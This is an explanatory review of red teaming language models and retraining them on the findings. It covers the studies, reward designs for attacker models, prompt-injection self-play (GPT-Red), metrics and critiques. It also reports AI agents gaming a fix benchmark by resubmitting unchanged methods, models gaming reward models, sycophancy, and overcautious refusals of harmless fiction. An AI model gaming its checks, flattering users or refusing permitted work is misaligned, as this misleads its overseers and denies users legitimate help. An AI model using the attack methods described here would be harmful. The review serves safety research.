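Testers' instructions usually describe the model and its safeguards, list the priority risks and explain how to report a problem. Deciding how much to prescribe is difficult. Testers may look only for problems the developer has already thought of if the instructions are too specific, or focus on easy targets and failures that would rarely matter if they are too open. OpenAI gives open instructions when it is looking for new risks, and sets fixed subjects and threat models when it wants to test known risks.

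A useful record of an attack contains the whole conversation, the type of harm, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for that rating. It should also show how often the attack works. Models generate text partly at random, so a prompt that produces a harmful response once may not do so again. Measuring the success rate therefore takes repeated attempts, and both human and automated graders make mistakes when judging them.

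When the results come in, OpenAI first checks whether its existing policies cover each example. If they don't, it has to write a new policy or change what it wants the model to do. For example, outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. The words could be harmless, so checking the transcript against a content policy would have missed the problem. OpenAI added safeguards and a test that detects departures from the approved voices.

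Developers can also turn findings into tests that are easy to repeat. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts like those from its red team. A language model passes requests to DALL-E 3, and OpenAI used a classifier to check whether that model refused or adequately rewrote requests that broke OpenAI's policy.

At Microsoft, the red team reports weaknesses and the teams responsible for each product develop the fixes. A newly discovered jailbreak would be useful to an attacker, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict limits on who can see such findings and a responsible process for disclosing them.

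### Anthropic's crowdworker study

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic in unusual detail. Many of the practical problems remain, though the models are long obsolete. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks.

Each worker wrote a short description of a planned attack and then talked to a model, usually for one to four turns. At every turn, the worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one. This doubled the chances of catching a failure and produced comparisons for preference training. Anthropic let the workers decide what was harmful. After each conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4, without knowing which model they had attacked.

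Anthropic used the comparisons from its largest prompted model to train a preference model, which scored responses for harmlessness. Two of the four types of chatbot in the study used this preference model. Each type came in sizes of 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

| Type of chatbot | How it worked | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model with one sample conversation in its prompt | No clear change with size |
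| Prompted | The same, with 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour | No clear change with size, and little different from plain |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 responses, from which the preference model chose the two least harmful | Hard to attack at every size |
| Reinforcement learning | Trained to write responses that the preference model scored highly | Harmlessness scores improved with size, matching rejection sampling at 52 billion parameters |

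The larger chatbots got better harmlessness scores, but these scores came from the same preference model that the chatbots had been trained to score well on. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type, which weakens the evidence that people found the larger chatbots harder to get harmful outputs from.

The researchers were surprised that prompting failed, because the same samples had made models less toxic in an earlier test with a fixed set of prompts. They suggest that the fixed prompts were less hostile than live conversation, where a person can change approach when an attack fails.

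Rejection sampling made the chatbots safest, but they tended to avoid harmful answers by being evasive, much like Xu and colleagues' chatbot that kept changing the subject.

Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but other people often disagreed. Three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rated the attacker's success on the same five-point scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The study's success rates therefore depend heavily on who judged the attacks.

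About 50 workers made some 80% of the attacks. The researchers checked whether the most active and most skilled workers had distorted the comparison between models, and found that the main results held. The attacks may still have covered the possible harms poorly. Some workers saved time by reusing a template and changing a word or two. Nobody tried to obtain malicious code, although the models had trained partly on Python code. Anthropic's staff also found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the published data.

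Ganguli and colleagues estimated that the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and that the full cost, including engineering and computing, was at least ten times that. They published the attacks for other researchers to use, although they recognised that someone could also use them to train a harmful model.

### Models that attack other models

Automated red teaming reduces the cost of each attack. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to write questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A classifier then judged whether each of the chatbot's answers was offensive.

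In the simplest version, the researchers prompted Gopher to continue a list of questions to ask someone. It produced 500,000 questions, 3.7% of which got an offensive reply. This gave the researchers 18,444 failures to examine without anyone having to write an attack.

To get offensive replies more often, the researchers then put successful questions into the prompt as examples, fine-tuned the attacker on them, and finally used reinforcement learning with the classifier's judgement as the reward. The most aggressive version of reinforcement learning got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well.

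Such repetition follows from the reward. Suppose an attacker has three attacks that succeed 90%, 60% and 50% of the time. If it uses them equally, its average reward is about 0.67. If it uses only the first, its average is 0.9. More generally, training tries to maximise

Σₓ p(x) r(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the attacker writes attack x and r(x) is the average reward for that attack. The probabilities add up to 1, so the total is greatest when all the probability goes to the attack with the highest reward. The hundredth copy of an attack earns as much as the first, although it tells the developer nothing new.

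Perez and colleagues limited the problem by penalizing the attacker for drifting too far from its starting point. InstructGPT's training used a similar penalty. A stronger penalty made the questions more varied but less often successful. At one setting, the questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid human attackers had written for an earlier dataset.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, address variety directly. In their method, which they developed at OpenAI, a language model first produces a long list of goals, such as getting advice on laundering money or on hijacking a car. For each goal it also writes a question that a grader can use to check whether the attack succeeded. Reinforcement learning then trains an attacker to pursue these goals, with the reward

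R = success × likeness to a sample × difference from earlier attacks × brevity.

Each goal comes with a sample attack that usually does not work. Staying close to the sample keeps the attacker from using the same text for every goal. The attacker makes several attempts at each goal, and from the second attempt onwards it earns more for trying something different. The brevity score discourages the attacker from padding old attacks with irrelevant text to make them look new. Because the scores are multiplied, a high score for effectiveness or originality cannot make up for a very low score on the other.

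To measure difference, the researchers convert each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. They then remove the part that reflects the goal, which leaves mainly the style of the attack. The score for a new attack is

D = 1 − (its similarity to the most similar earlier attempt).

If an attack has a similarity of 0.9 to one earlier attempt and 0.3 to another, it scores 0.1. The attacker therefore gains little by alternating between two familiar approaches.

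The researchers tested several attackers against GPT-4 Turbo, a model with safety training. In this table, a higher variety figure means the attacks differed more in style.

| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with a sample attack, no training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained with success as the main reward | 96% | 0.05 |
| Trained on separate goals with sample attacks | 89% | 0.31 |
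| Also rewarded for differing from earlier attempts | 86% | 0.38 |
| Also rewarded for differing in style | 79% | 0.48 |

The final version succeeded somewhat less often but produced far more varied attacks, although results differed considerably between training runs. These success rates count any response that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as unsafe. When the researchers checked whether the attacker had achieved the goal it was given, the attackers in the last two rows succeeded only 3% of the time. They had learned to get some kind of unsafe response and mostly did not follow their instructions. Their attacks were more varied than before, but a developer could not rely on them to cover a list of specific harms.

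The method followed instructions better when the researchers applied it to prompt injection. No general moderation tool can detect a successful injection, since the same response may be right for one user and wrong for another, so the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the attacker achieved its particular goal. The attacker rewarded for style succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 2% without training.

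Researchers are now trying to build attackers that can pursue goals they were not trained on. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA took goals for their attacker from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. It contains probes, which are prompts designed to provoke a particular failure, and detectors, which check responses for that failure. The researchers used descriptions of the goals but left out garak's prompts, so that their attacker would have to write its own.

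A large model turned each description into specific examples, possible disguises for the request and a marking guide. A much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, used the examples and disguises to write attacks. A judge then applied the marking guide to the target's responses. During training, a successful attack earned a reward of 1, a failed one 0 and an unusable output −0.2.

On the goals used in training, the attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85%. On new goals it rose only from 21% to 29%, although another version of the attacker reached 38%. The researchers graded the new goals with garak's detectors and the others with marking guides, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the attacker often failed when given only a description of a new goal. For some goals no attack worked, because the large model had changed them so much that garak was checking for something else.

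The best trained attackers produced slightly less varied attacks than the model did before training. Rewarding variety sometimes made the attacks both more varied and more successful, but it also made training unstable and ruined some runs.

Microsoft uses automation less ambitiously. Its open-source toolkit PyRIT supplies prompts, rewrites them in different forms, carries out known attack strategies and scores the responses. A human tester chooses the objective and which of these functions to use. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the toolkit let their team test more products and estimate how often a failure occurs, which would take a long time by hand.

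### What people and models each find

Models can now beat people at reaching a fixed goal. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that succeeded in 84% of a set of prompt-injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. But because the goals were set in advance, the comparison does not show whether models or people would be better at noticing a kind of harm that nobody had listed.

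An apparent success in red teaming can come from a fault in the classifier rather than a harmful output. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), an automated attacker got responses from the target that a classifier rated more likely than not to be toxic, which none of the human participants managed. But in one of these successes, the attacker asked whether a cat was a good friend, and the target replied that cats are incapable of friendship. The classifier gave this response a 99% probability of being toxic.

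People and models also write different kinds of questions when they attack a chatbot. In Perez and colleagues' study, 36% of the questions written by people were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of those from attacker models trained with reinforcement learning and 2.3% of those from the simplest attacker model. The automated questions were therefore more likely to expose cases where an innocent user would receive an offensive reply. Automation also revealed patterns that appear only across many conversations, such as the chatbot discussing some groups of people more offensively than others.

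Human testers are more useful when nobody has identified the problem yet. A model instructed to find hate speech, for example, would not have been told to report that GPT-4o was imitating somebody's voice. People are also better able to judge whether a reply to someone in distress is cold or likely to make things worse. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a combination in which people help identify issues and models generate examples and attacks on a larger scale. This makes sense as long as people keep looking for new issues, since an automated attacker will otherwise just test known issues more thoroughly.

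### Pay and exposure to disturbing material

Anthropic paid most of its crowdworkers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Workers could finish at least two sets an hour, so they could earn at least $15 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. Paying by the set rewarded speed, and probably encouraged the templates that some workers used. Workers hired through another platform, including the reviewers who later read the conversations, earned at least $20 an hour. Specialists in online safety had advised paying workers for their time, because quotas add to the stress of seeing harmful material.

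The attackers could choose their own subjects and avoid any they found upsetting. Reviewers had less control because they read what other people had written. Anthropic let them preview each conversation and skip it. It also set up a group chat where they could talk to one another and to the researchers, and advised workers to take breaks and limit their hours.

In an optional survey, reviewers rated how the work made them feel on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive", and several said that they enjoyed the work. These results are only partly reassuring because they come from 49 responses by 15 people, who had volunteered for the task and received the survey from the company that was paying them. The survey also cannot show how months of full-time work would affect reviewers.

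Both companies with permanent programmes recognise that red teaming can harm testers psychologically. Ahmad and colleagues warn that testers from marginalised groups are especially at risk, and recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers need to be able to step away from a task. Automation can reduce the amount of disturbing material people have to read, but it helps less with cases that need human judgement, which may be among the most upsetting.

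### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer and colleagues argue that when companies or governments present red teaming as an answer to every risk from AI, it comes close to security theater, which looks reassuring but provides little protection. They examined six case studies and surveyed 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red teaming is, who should do it or what should happen afterwards. A 2023 US executive order called for red teaming but left these questions open. If almost any test counts as red teaming, a company can truthfully say it has red-teamed a model even if it learned little about the model.

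The case studies support part of this charge. Testers found harmful behaviour in every exercise, but no developer withheld its model as a result. Only half of the developers published specific examples of the behaviour, and it was often unclear whether they had fixed the problems. A company's own testers may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and outside testers usually have no power to block one.

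Researchers who reported jailbreaks to OpenAI and Anthropic also found that most of the weaknesses persisted. Feffer and colleagues mention one exception, a way of making ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work but changed its terms of use to forbid it, so an outsider who checks the fix may now be violating those terms.

They also complain, less convincingly, that 69 of the 104 papers studied only harms on which people may disagree, while 19 studied only harms that everyone would reject, such as leaks of private data. But they count instructions for building a bomb among the disputed harms, because the information is available elsewhere and some people might accept it in context. Many developers would put such instructions in the other group, which would reduce the imbalance.

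*STAR* (2024) uses "red teaming" as an umbrella term for any method of probing a system adversarially to understand how it might fail. Penetration testing and crowdworkers' conversations can both fit that description. A term this broad is still useful to researchers, who can explain what they did in each case, but it does not help a regulator decide whether a company has done enough of the right kind of testing.

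Bullwinkel and colleagues answer the sceptics by setting a lower goal for red teaming. They do not think anyone can guarantee that an AI system is safe. They compare red teaming to ordinary computer security, which aims to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They also distinguish red teaming from benchmarks, which measure already defined harms. A red team looks for harms that are new or specific to one product, so nobody can specify the whole procedure in advance.

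Feffer and colleagues' evidence supports this last point. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They also acknowledge that companies may do more in private than they disclose. They mainly object to treating red teaming as proof of safety, and Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI agree. Ahmad and colleagues cite their paper, accept that red teaming is "not a panacea", and say that it needs to be paired with thresholds set by outsiders and accountability for the risks it uncovers.

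The criticism therefore applies most strongly to a company that announces a red-teaming exercise and reveals little else. Feffer and colleagues want every report to state at least what resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings and what other tests it ran. The accounts from OpenAI and Microsoft explain how red teaming is done and give useful examples, but neither reports this information for a complete campaign. Anthropic's 2022 study comes closer because Anthropic published the attacks, the costs and the disagreements between graders.

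## Retraining on the findings and repeating the cycle

After a red team reports its findings, the developer has to change how the model responds to those requests without spoiling its responses to others. The work follows a loop of seven steps:

1. Testers attack the current model, and a grader marks which attempts produced a harmful output.
2. The developer clusters the failures by kind of harm and kind of attack, to find weaknesses that many of them share.
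3. Writers or a model compose correct responses for each cluster, and add new variations on the attack and harmless requests that resemble it.
4. The developer mixes these examples with those from earlier rounds and with general training data.
5. Training on the mixture produces a candidate model.
6. Regression tests check whether the candidate has become worse at anything the old model did well. They cover attacks from earlier rounds, harmless requests and general ability. If the candidate fails, the developer changes the mixture and returns to step 5.
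7. A candidate that passes becomes the current model, and the testers attack again.

### From one failure to a training set

Steps 2 to 6 involve many small decisions that developers rarely publish. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had an AI agent make these decisions and recorded the results. The agent starts from a single conversation in which a small open model misbehaved. It guesses which feature of the request caused the failure, then writes 20 harmful requests with that feature and 20 harmless counterparts. After seeing how often the model fails on the harmful requests and is overcautious on the harmless ones, the agent makes further guesses, each one or two changes away from an earlier one. Ten repetitions produce 50 to 60 clusters.

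The agent keeps about a tenth of the clusters out of training, choosing ones that differ clearly from the rest, to test whether a fix extends beyond the kinds of request in the training data. It then fine-tunes the model up to 30 times with different settings and data mixtures. It aims for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on general benchmarks, and as few false alarms on harmless requests as possible.

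One of the faults was sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. The retrained model failed on 5.3% of the requests in the clusters that the agent had kept out of the training data. On a sycophancy test from other researchers, however, the failure rate fell only from 68% to 42%. The agent's clusters were an easier test because they came from the same source as the training data.

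The mixture of training data mattered as much as the safety examples in it. When Zhang and colleagues reused one model's settings on another, the second model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 46% to 12%. Most of the questions have ten options, so 12% is close to what guessing would score. The agent avoided this damage by making general data 85% of the mixture, but the remaining 15% reduced sycophantic failures only slightly. Zhang and colleagues recommend including safety examples in the main fine-tuning data from the start, because further training on a finished model makes it more likely to lose abilities it already had.

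### Why one pass is not enough

Testers first find the failures that are easiest to reach with the methods they know. Retraining closes those routes, leaving others that may have been too much trouble to look for before. It can also create new weaknesses.

Zhang and colleagues tried a single round of red teaming and fine-tuning against jailbreaks that combine several tricks. They generated ten times as many prompts as they needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst responses, and fine-tuned the model on corrected versions of those responses. The model still failed on 19% of similar requests. They attribute this partly to how they chose the prompts, since the generator did not adapt its prompts to the model's responses.

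A fix can also weaken the model elsewhere. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to resist another model's attacks, finishing with supervised fine-tuning on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The average harm score fell by 43.2% against five kinds of attack that were absent from training. But on one of the two test sets, the score for translated requests rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. That score is still low, but the training had slightly weakened the model's safety in other languages.

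The same model's score on a general conversation test dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, and it became more likely to refuse harmless fiction and role-play. It refused none of 100 everyday requests, so a regression test made up only of such requests would have missed both problems.

Old failures can return because one set of weights produces all of the model's responses. In a simplified form, fine-tuning reduces the total

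L = w₁L_new + w₂L_old + w₃L_general,

where each L is the average loss on one part of the mixture and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose the model gives the first token of a correct refusal to an old attack a probability of 0.9, and training on new examples happens to lower it to 0.3. The loss on that token rises from 0.11 to 1.20. If the mixture contains no old examples, w₂ is 0 and the total does not change, so training does nothing to restore the refusal. If w₂ is 0.2 and the other old examples change in the same way, the total rises by about 0.22, and training pushes the probability back up.

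Developers can catch such losses by testing each new version against the attacks from every earlier round. *RvB* (2026) did this over four rounds and found that the latest defences stopped more attacks than earlier ones did, including attacks from the first round. These defences were guardrails around a model, so the result does not show that fine-tuning would preserve old fixes as well. *ReSI* (2026) applies the check to retrained models and uses a new version as the next target only after validating it. Four models became more resistant to the attacks the process identified and kept their existing defences, but the experiments covered a limited number of rounds.

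### Human red teams at Microsoft and Meta

Two older accounts describe how companies applied this loop to models they released. Both models are now outdated, but the way their developers measured progress is still instructive.

Microsoft used what it called a "break-fix" cycle to make its Phi-3 models safer in 2024. The five stages were assembling safety data, training on it, running benchmarks, red teaming the best candidates and listing the weaknesses to address in the next set of data. Safety data went into both fine-tuning and preference training, so the effects of the two methods cannot be separated in the results. The red team worked independently of the people training the model and chose its categories of harm from Microsoft's general standard, so it could look for harms that the training data did not cover. Its testers played an ordinary user who asks directly for harmful content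 and a somewhat more skilled one who uses known jailbreaks, in both single prompts and longer conversations.

After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to the red team's prompts. According to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, repeating the cycle addressed many more risks than a single fine-tuning job typically could.

The 75% figure overstates the improvement because the red team's findings had guided the training. The test therefore concentrated on weaknesses that Microsoft already knew about and had tried to fix, whereas an attacker can try something else. The figure also compares models with and without safety training, so it includes everything the first round achieved and doesn't show how much the later rounds added.

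Microsoft's automated conversation tests, which did not depend on the red team's prompts, suggest a smaller improvement against jailbreaks. The three Phi-3 models produced harmful content in 10.7% to 12.3% of these tests, compared with 15.0% for Phi-2, an older and smaller model. The comparison is rough because the two generations differ in more than safety training. When Microsoft later tested a Phi-3.5 model, role-play over several turns still got it to produce violent and sexual content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages tested.

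Meta used more than 350 testers for Llama 2 in 2023, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. They worked in several rounds over several months. After each exercise, Meta analysed the conversations by type of risk and severity and used them for fine-tuning and preference training.

According to the testers' comments, early versions gave harmful answers without noting any problem. Slightly later versions said the content was inappropriate and then provided it anyway. Meta reports that the latest versions had stopped doing this.

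*Llama 2* (2023) measures progress by how many violation-producing prompts each tester wrote per hour. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45, so the average time to find a failure rose from about 33 minutes to 2 hours and 13 minutes. This is better evidence than Microsoft's 75%, because testers could write new attacks against each version. But Meta gives the figure only for its smallest model and does not say whether testers were equally skilled in each round.

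Meta also retested new candidate models on the prompts that had produced violations in the previous exercise. On average, 90% of those prompts no longer produced violations. About one known failure in ten survived retraining, even though Meta had the exact prompts.

### Training an attacker and a target in turn

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, tried to replace most of this human work with a second model. They began with a LLaMA model of 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on general instructions, and used it to create both an attacker and a target. People wrote about 2,400 starting prompts, of which roughly 1,700 were for training. Each round then ran as follows:

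1. The attacker writes new prompts similar to those that worked in the previous round.
2. The target answers them.
3. Two reward models score each answer, one for safety and the other for helpfulness.
4. If the safety score is low, the prompt joins the attacker's training data. If both scores are high, the prompt and answer join the target's training data.
5. Supervised fine-tuning updates both models.

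Oddly, this selection means the target learns from attacks it has already withstood, while the attacks that defeated it are used to train the attacker. Ge and colleagues partly made up for this in the first round by adding answers the target wrote under a safety instruction. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt, which gave the target more chances to produce a good one.

The table shows the share of prompts that produced an unsafe answer, as judged by the safety reward model.

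| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set written by people for this study | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Fixed set from Anthropic | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

After the second round, about one in ten prompts from the fixed sets still worked, while the current attacker succeeded almost a third of the time. Both the target and the attacker had improved. A developer who only reran old prompts would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance to an attacker who adapts.

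The gains on the fixed sets also shrank quickly. On the first set, the failure rate fell by 16 percentage points in the first round but by about one point, or eight of the set's 752 prompts, in the fourth. Ge and colleagues stopped there because most of the attacker's prompts no longer drew harmful responses, and they could not gather enough training data for another round. They suggest using human testers or other kinds of attack to go further.

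Unsafe answers on the first set fell by 85% according to the reward model's scores, but human raters found a drop from 17.2% to 8.0%, or slightly more than half. The reward model had been used to choose the target's training examples, so the target had learned to give answers that scored well on that model in particular. The raters found violations in 4.2% of answers from the largest Llama 2 chat model, so months of human testing still gave a better result. The automated rounds also reduced helpfulness scores by 3% to 4% on the study's own test.

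Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, extended MART's method from single prompts to conversations of up to five turns, in which an attacker can hide its purpose at first. They trained the target model with reinforcement learning, rewarding each reply according to how the rest of the conversation turned out, so that the model would learn to avoid early replies that led to trouble later. Each round used 600 attack goals and 1,000 harmless prompts.

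| Attacks on a model with 7 billion parameters | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final version of the trained attacker | 74.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| ActorAttack, a method absent from training | 43.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| RedQueen, another method absent from training | 57.5% | 31.0% | 24.5% | 19.5% |

Most of the reduction again came in the first round. The model was also better protected against two unfamiliar attack methods, although these too spread an attack over several turns. When Guo and colleagues trained the same model with MART's method, their attacker still succeeded 48.5% of the time after three rounds, which suggests that training on single prompts prepares a model poorly for long conversations. The effect on false refusals is unclear, because one of their two measures rose by 5.62% and the other, based on XSTest, fell.

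### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger version of the same idea. It trained GPT-Red, an attacker based on GPT-5.5, through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which opposing models improve against each other. This training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent main models.

At each step, the training system picks a task, such as summarising an inbox, and one of several defending models. It gives GPT-Red a harmful goal and control over one limited part of what the defender will read, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. If the attack breaks the rules of the exercise, GPT-Red gets no reward. Otherwise, GPT-Red gets a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal, and the defender gets one if it resists and completes its original task. The defender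 has to complete the task because it could otherwise succeed by refusing to read email at all.

OpenAI's training records show that the defender's weak points changed during training. In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then rose again when the attacker found another. With a single defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. Training the attacker against a varied group of defenders made this less of a problem, because an attack that beat one defender often failed against the others.

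GPT-Red outscored human testers 84% to 13% in attacks on GPT-5.1, an older model. Part of the gap probably comes from GPT-Red's ability to practise its attacks. GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's training, did about as well as the human testers when it had to submit an attack untested, and much better when it could practise on the target.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. Its tests include hidden instructions and direct prompt injections, which are chat messages written to override higher-priority instructions.

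| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's hidden instructions in the scenarios used to compare it with people | Under 4% |
| Strong hidden-instruction attacks, datasets and a type of task kept out of training | From 11% to just under 50% |
| Human testers' hidden instructions from a 2025 competition | 0% |

The lowest figure for GPT-Red's attacks is for the kind of injection whose outcome is easiest to check automatically, and GPT-Red had also supplied GPT-5.6's training data. The third row is more informative about new situations. For that test, OpenAI trained the model on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also left out all tasks in which an agent writes software. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, since OpenAI acknowledges noise in every test. Even so,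 the results show that protection differs greatly between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injection that worked on GPT-5.1 about 95% of the time but works on GPT-5.6 less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also found no loss in general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

These results support reinforcement learning against a trained attacker, but do not show what supervised fine-tuning would achieve alone. Self-play requires a way to check the outcome of each attack, such as whether the agent sent a file to a stranger, but not a written response, so the model can learn from far more attacks than anyone could answer by hand. Requests for dangerous information are harder to score this way. GPT-Red had less training on them, so its figures are weak evidence of how well a chatbot would resist someone asking for help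 with a weapon.

### AI agents that devise the fix

GPT-Red automates the search for failures, while *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) automates the work of fixing them. In this August 2026 study, largely from Anthropic, AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known problems in small open models, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception and privacy violations.

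For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

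c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives 0.5, because it closes half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these values, which is zero if any value is zero. A method that improved results on two benchmarks but did nothing for a third therefore scored zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

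The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents did better on all seven problems the researchers addressed, passing the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

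The humans had to submit an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest. Developers can learn more from how much the agents gained by testing a fix, seeing where it fell short and changing it. Optimising for a single benchmark did not produce a fix that generalised, which is another reason to cluster failures from several sources before retraining.

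For jailbreaks, the agents combined supervised fine-tuning with direct changes to the part of the model's internal activity associated with refusing, then switched to preference training once that scored better. Most of their methods trained the model on its own outputs, because the rules prohibited copying from a stronger model.

In a further experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. It had to address all ten problems together, since fixing one can make another worse. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the agent produced a version with an alignment score of 65%, using about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The unfinished version had already received some safety-related fine-tuning, and the score covers only the ten problems the agent was told to fix.

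The agents also needed supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The process cannot start until somebody has built a benchmark for the problem, so it speeds up repairs but still depends on red teaming to find the problems.

### What another round costs and finds

Finding failures takes longer as the model improves. At the rates Meta measured for Llama 2, finding 1,000 violating prompts would take about 560 hours of testing at the start and 2,200 hours after several rounds. Automated attacks also become less efficient. By the fourth round of MART, the attacker needed about three times as many prompts for each success as in the first.

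Fixing the failures that red teaming finds has become comparatively cheap. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding the processors used for training, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960. Eight hours of one human researcher's time, at the study's rate of $150 an hour, costs $1,200. By contrast, Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming exercise with crowdworkers cost at least $600,000. OpenAI searched GPT-5.6 automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on a single A100, a processor released in 2020.

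Whether another round is worthwhile depends on the severity of the remaining failures as well as their number. One universal jailbreak found in a late round may matter more than hundreds of rude replies found in the first. But removing the last few failures can also make the model less useful. *ARES* (2026) attacked a model again after one round of automated repair and found that the rate of successful attacks had fallen from 63.5% to 4.3%. Many of the remaining cases were ambiguous, and the paper argues that training the model to avoid them would make it refuse too many legitimate requests. The paper didn't test this by measuring a further round, but the false refusals in other studies make it plausible.

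A low rate of new failures may also mean either that the model has become hard to attack or that this attacker has run out of ideas. When a round finds few new failures, a developer can learn more by changing the testers or the method of attack than by repeating the same exercise. Users will keep trying new approaches after release. OpenAI continues automated red teaming of GPT-5.6 while the model is in use, and when somebody reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces the attack, adds a mitigation and tests again.

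## Measuring whether a round worked

At the end of a round, the developer compares the retrained model with the old one to see whether it is safer and still useful. Four measures are common.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Attempts that produced a harmful output ÷ all attempts |
| Harmless response rate | Responses to risky prompts that the grader judged not harmful ÷ all responses to those prompts |
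| False refusal rate | Harmless requests that the model refused ÷ all harmless requests in the test |
| Expert hours to a working attack | Hours that skilled testers spent ÷ working attacks they found |

An attack success rate means little unless it is reported with the number of tries allowed. If a jailbreak works 5% of the time, a tester who can repeat it ten times has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of succeeding at least once. For the same model and jailbreak, one developer could report 5% by counting single tries and another could report 40% by counting sets of ten. A rude reply and instructions for a weapon also count equally toward the rate.

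The harmless response rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts. GPT-4o looked nearly perfect on OpenAI's standard harmful requests but not on harder ones. By the time of GPT-5.2, the standard set had become too easy to show much progress, so OpenAI had added conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use. OpenAI warns that error rates on these do not represent ordinary traffic. To estimate the rate in ordinary traffic, it used the mix of conversations people had with GPT-5.2 Thinking. It calculated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would not break its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million outputs before any outside filter acts.

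The false refusal rate exposes a model that scores well by refusing everything, but it doesn't count replies in which the model lectures the user and answers only half the question.

The number of hours experts need to find a jailbreak is closer to what a real attacker faces, because testers can change their approach when something fails. But it also depends on the testers' skill and tools, and it measures only the effort of finding a jailbreak, not of reusing it. If an expert spends 500 hours finding one and then posts it online, someone else can copy it in a minute.

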